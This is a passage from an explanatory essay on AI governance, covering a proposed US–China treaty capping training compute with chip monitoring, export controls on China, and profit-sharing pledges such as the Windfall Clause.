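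Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Training DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above that limit, perhaps for decades.

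To verify this, the countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. A secret project would therefore have to hide far more chips or train with far less computing power. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed, so the agreement would also restrict some AI research.

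Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They also say that the political will doesn't exist yet. They think the drawbacks are worth accepting because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction too high. Someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 might well decide otherwise.

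### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The most common argument against American restraint is that China would overtake the United States and might build AGI with fewer safeguards. The small American lead supports this worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might be able to pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Amodei replies that the United States can slow down at home if it also slows China down. He would stop China from buying advanced chips and the machines that make them, and from renting the same chips in foreign data centres. He would also protect American models from theft and crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. If these measures halved the speed of Chinese progress, a six-month lead would take a year to disappear.

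There is some evidence that limited computing power constrains Chinese companies. Since November 19, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres.

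However, some chips get past the export controls. PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026) that Huang now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Even perfect controls would do little good if somebody stole a finished model, which is one reason Anthropic delayed its next training run to improve security.

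Controls may also make a treaty harder to reach or enforce. The kind of verification Scher and colleagues propose depends on there being few chip suppliers, and a country that can't buy foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the controls. He points to a hotline the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is far less than a treaty, but it shows that the two governments can cooperate on something.

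Lifland and his colleagues think the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, they would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China. They agree with Amodei that a lead gives a country room for caution, but they think that making AGI safe will take many years and that chip controls are unlikely to provide a lead that long.

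### Sharing the winnings

Companies would have less reason to race if winning were worth less to them. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extreme profits, such as those above 1% of the world's total economic output. That threshold is more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever made in profit, so the promise would cost a company almost nothing unless it earned profits on that scale. Companies are also easiest to persuade while nobody knows which of them will win.

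Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how such a promise would affect the race. In the baseline, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If the companies agreed to divide half of the winner's prize equally among themselves, the required cut would fall to 4.5 points. If they gave that half to the rest of the world instead, the required cut would fall only to about 5.8 points, because the losing companies would get none of it and each company would have more to gain from winning than if they shared it.

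Either version weakens the motive to race without removing it. Neither does much to deter controllers who want to be first or want power, since a founder who gave away nearly all the profits from an AGI would still decide what it did.

Companies can also abandon the promise before it costs them anything. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when it needed to raise more money and was still far from making such profits. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to drop, but a company with profits large enough to trigger the clause could afford to fight it for years.

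Anthropic's founders have made a personal version of the promise by pledging to give away most of their shares, but the pledge covers only about 8% of the company. Other shareholders would still profit just as much if Anthropic reached AGI first.
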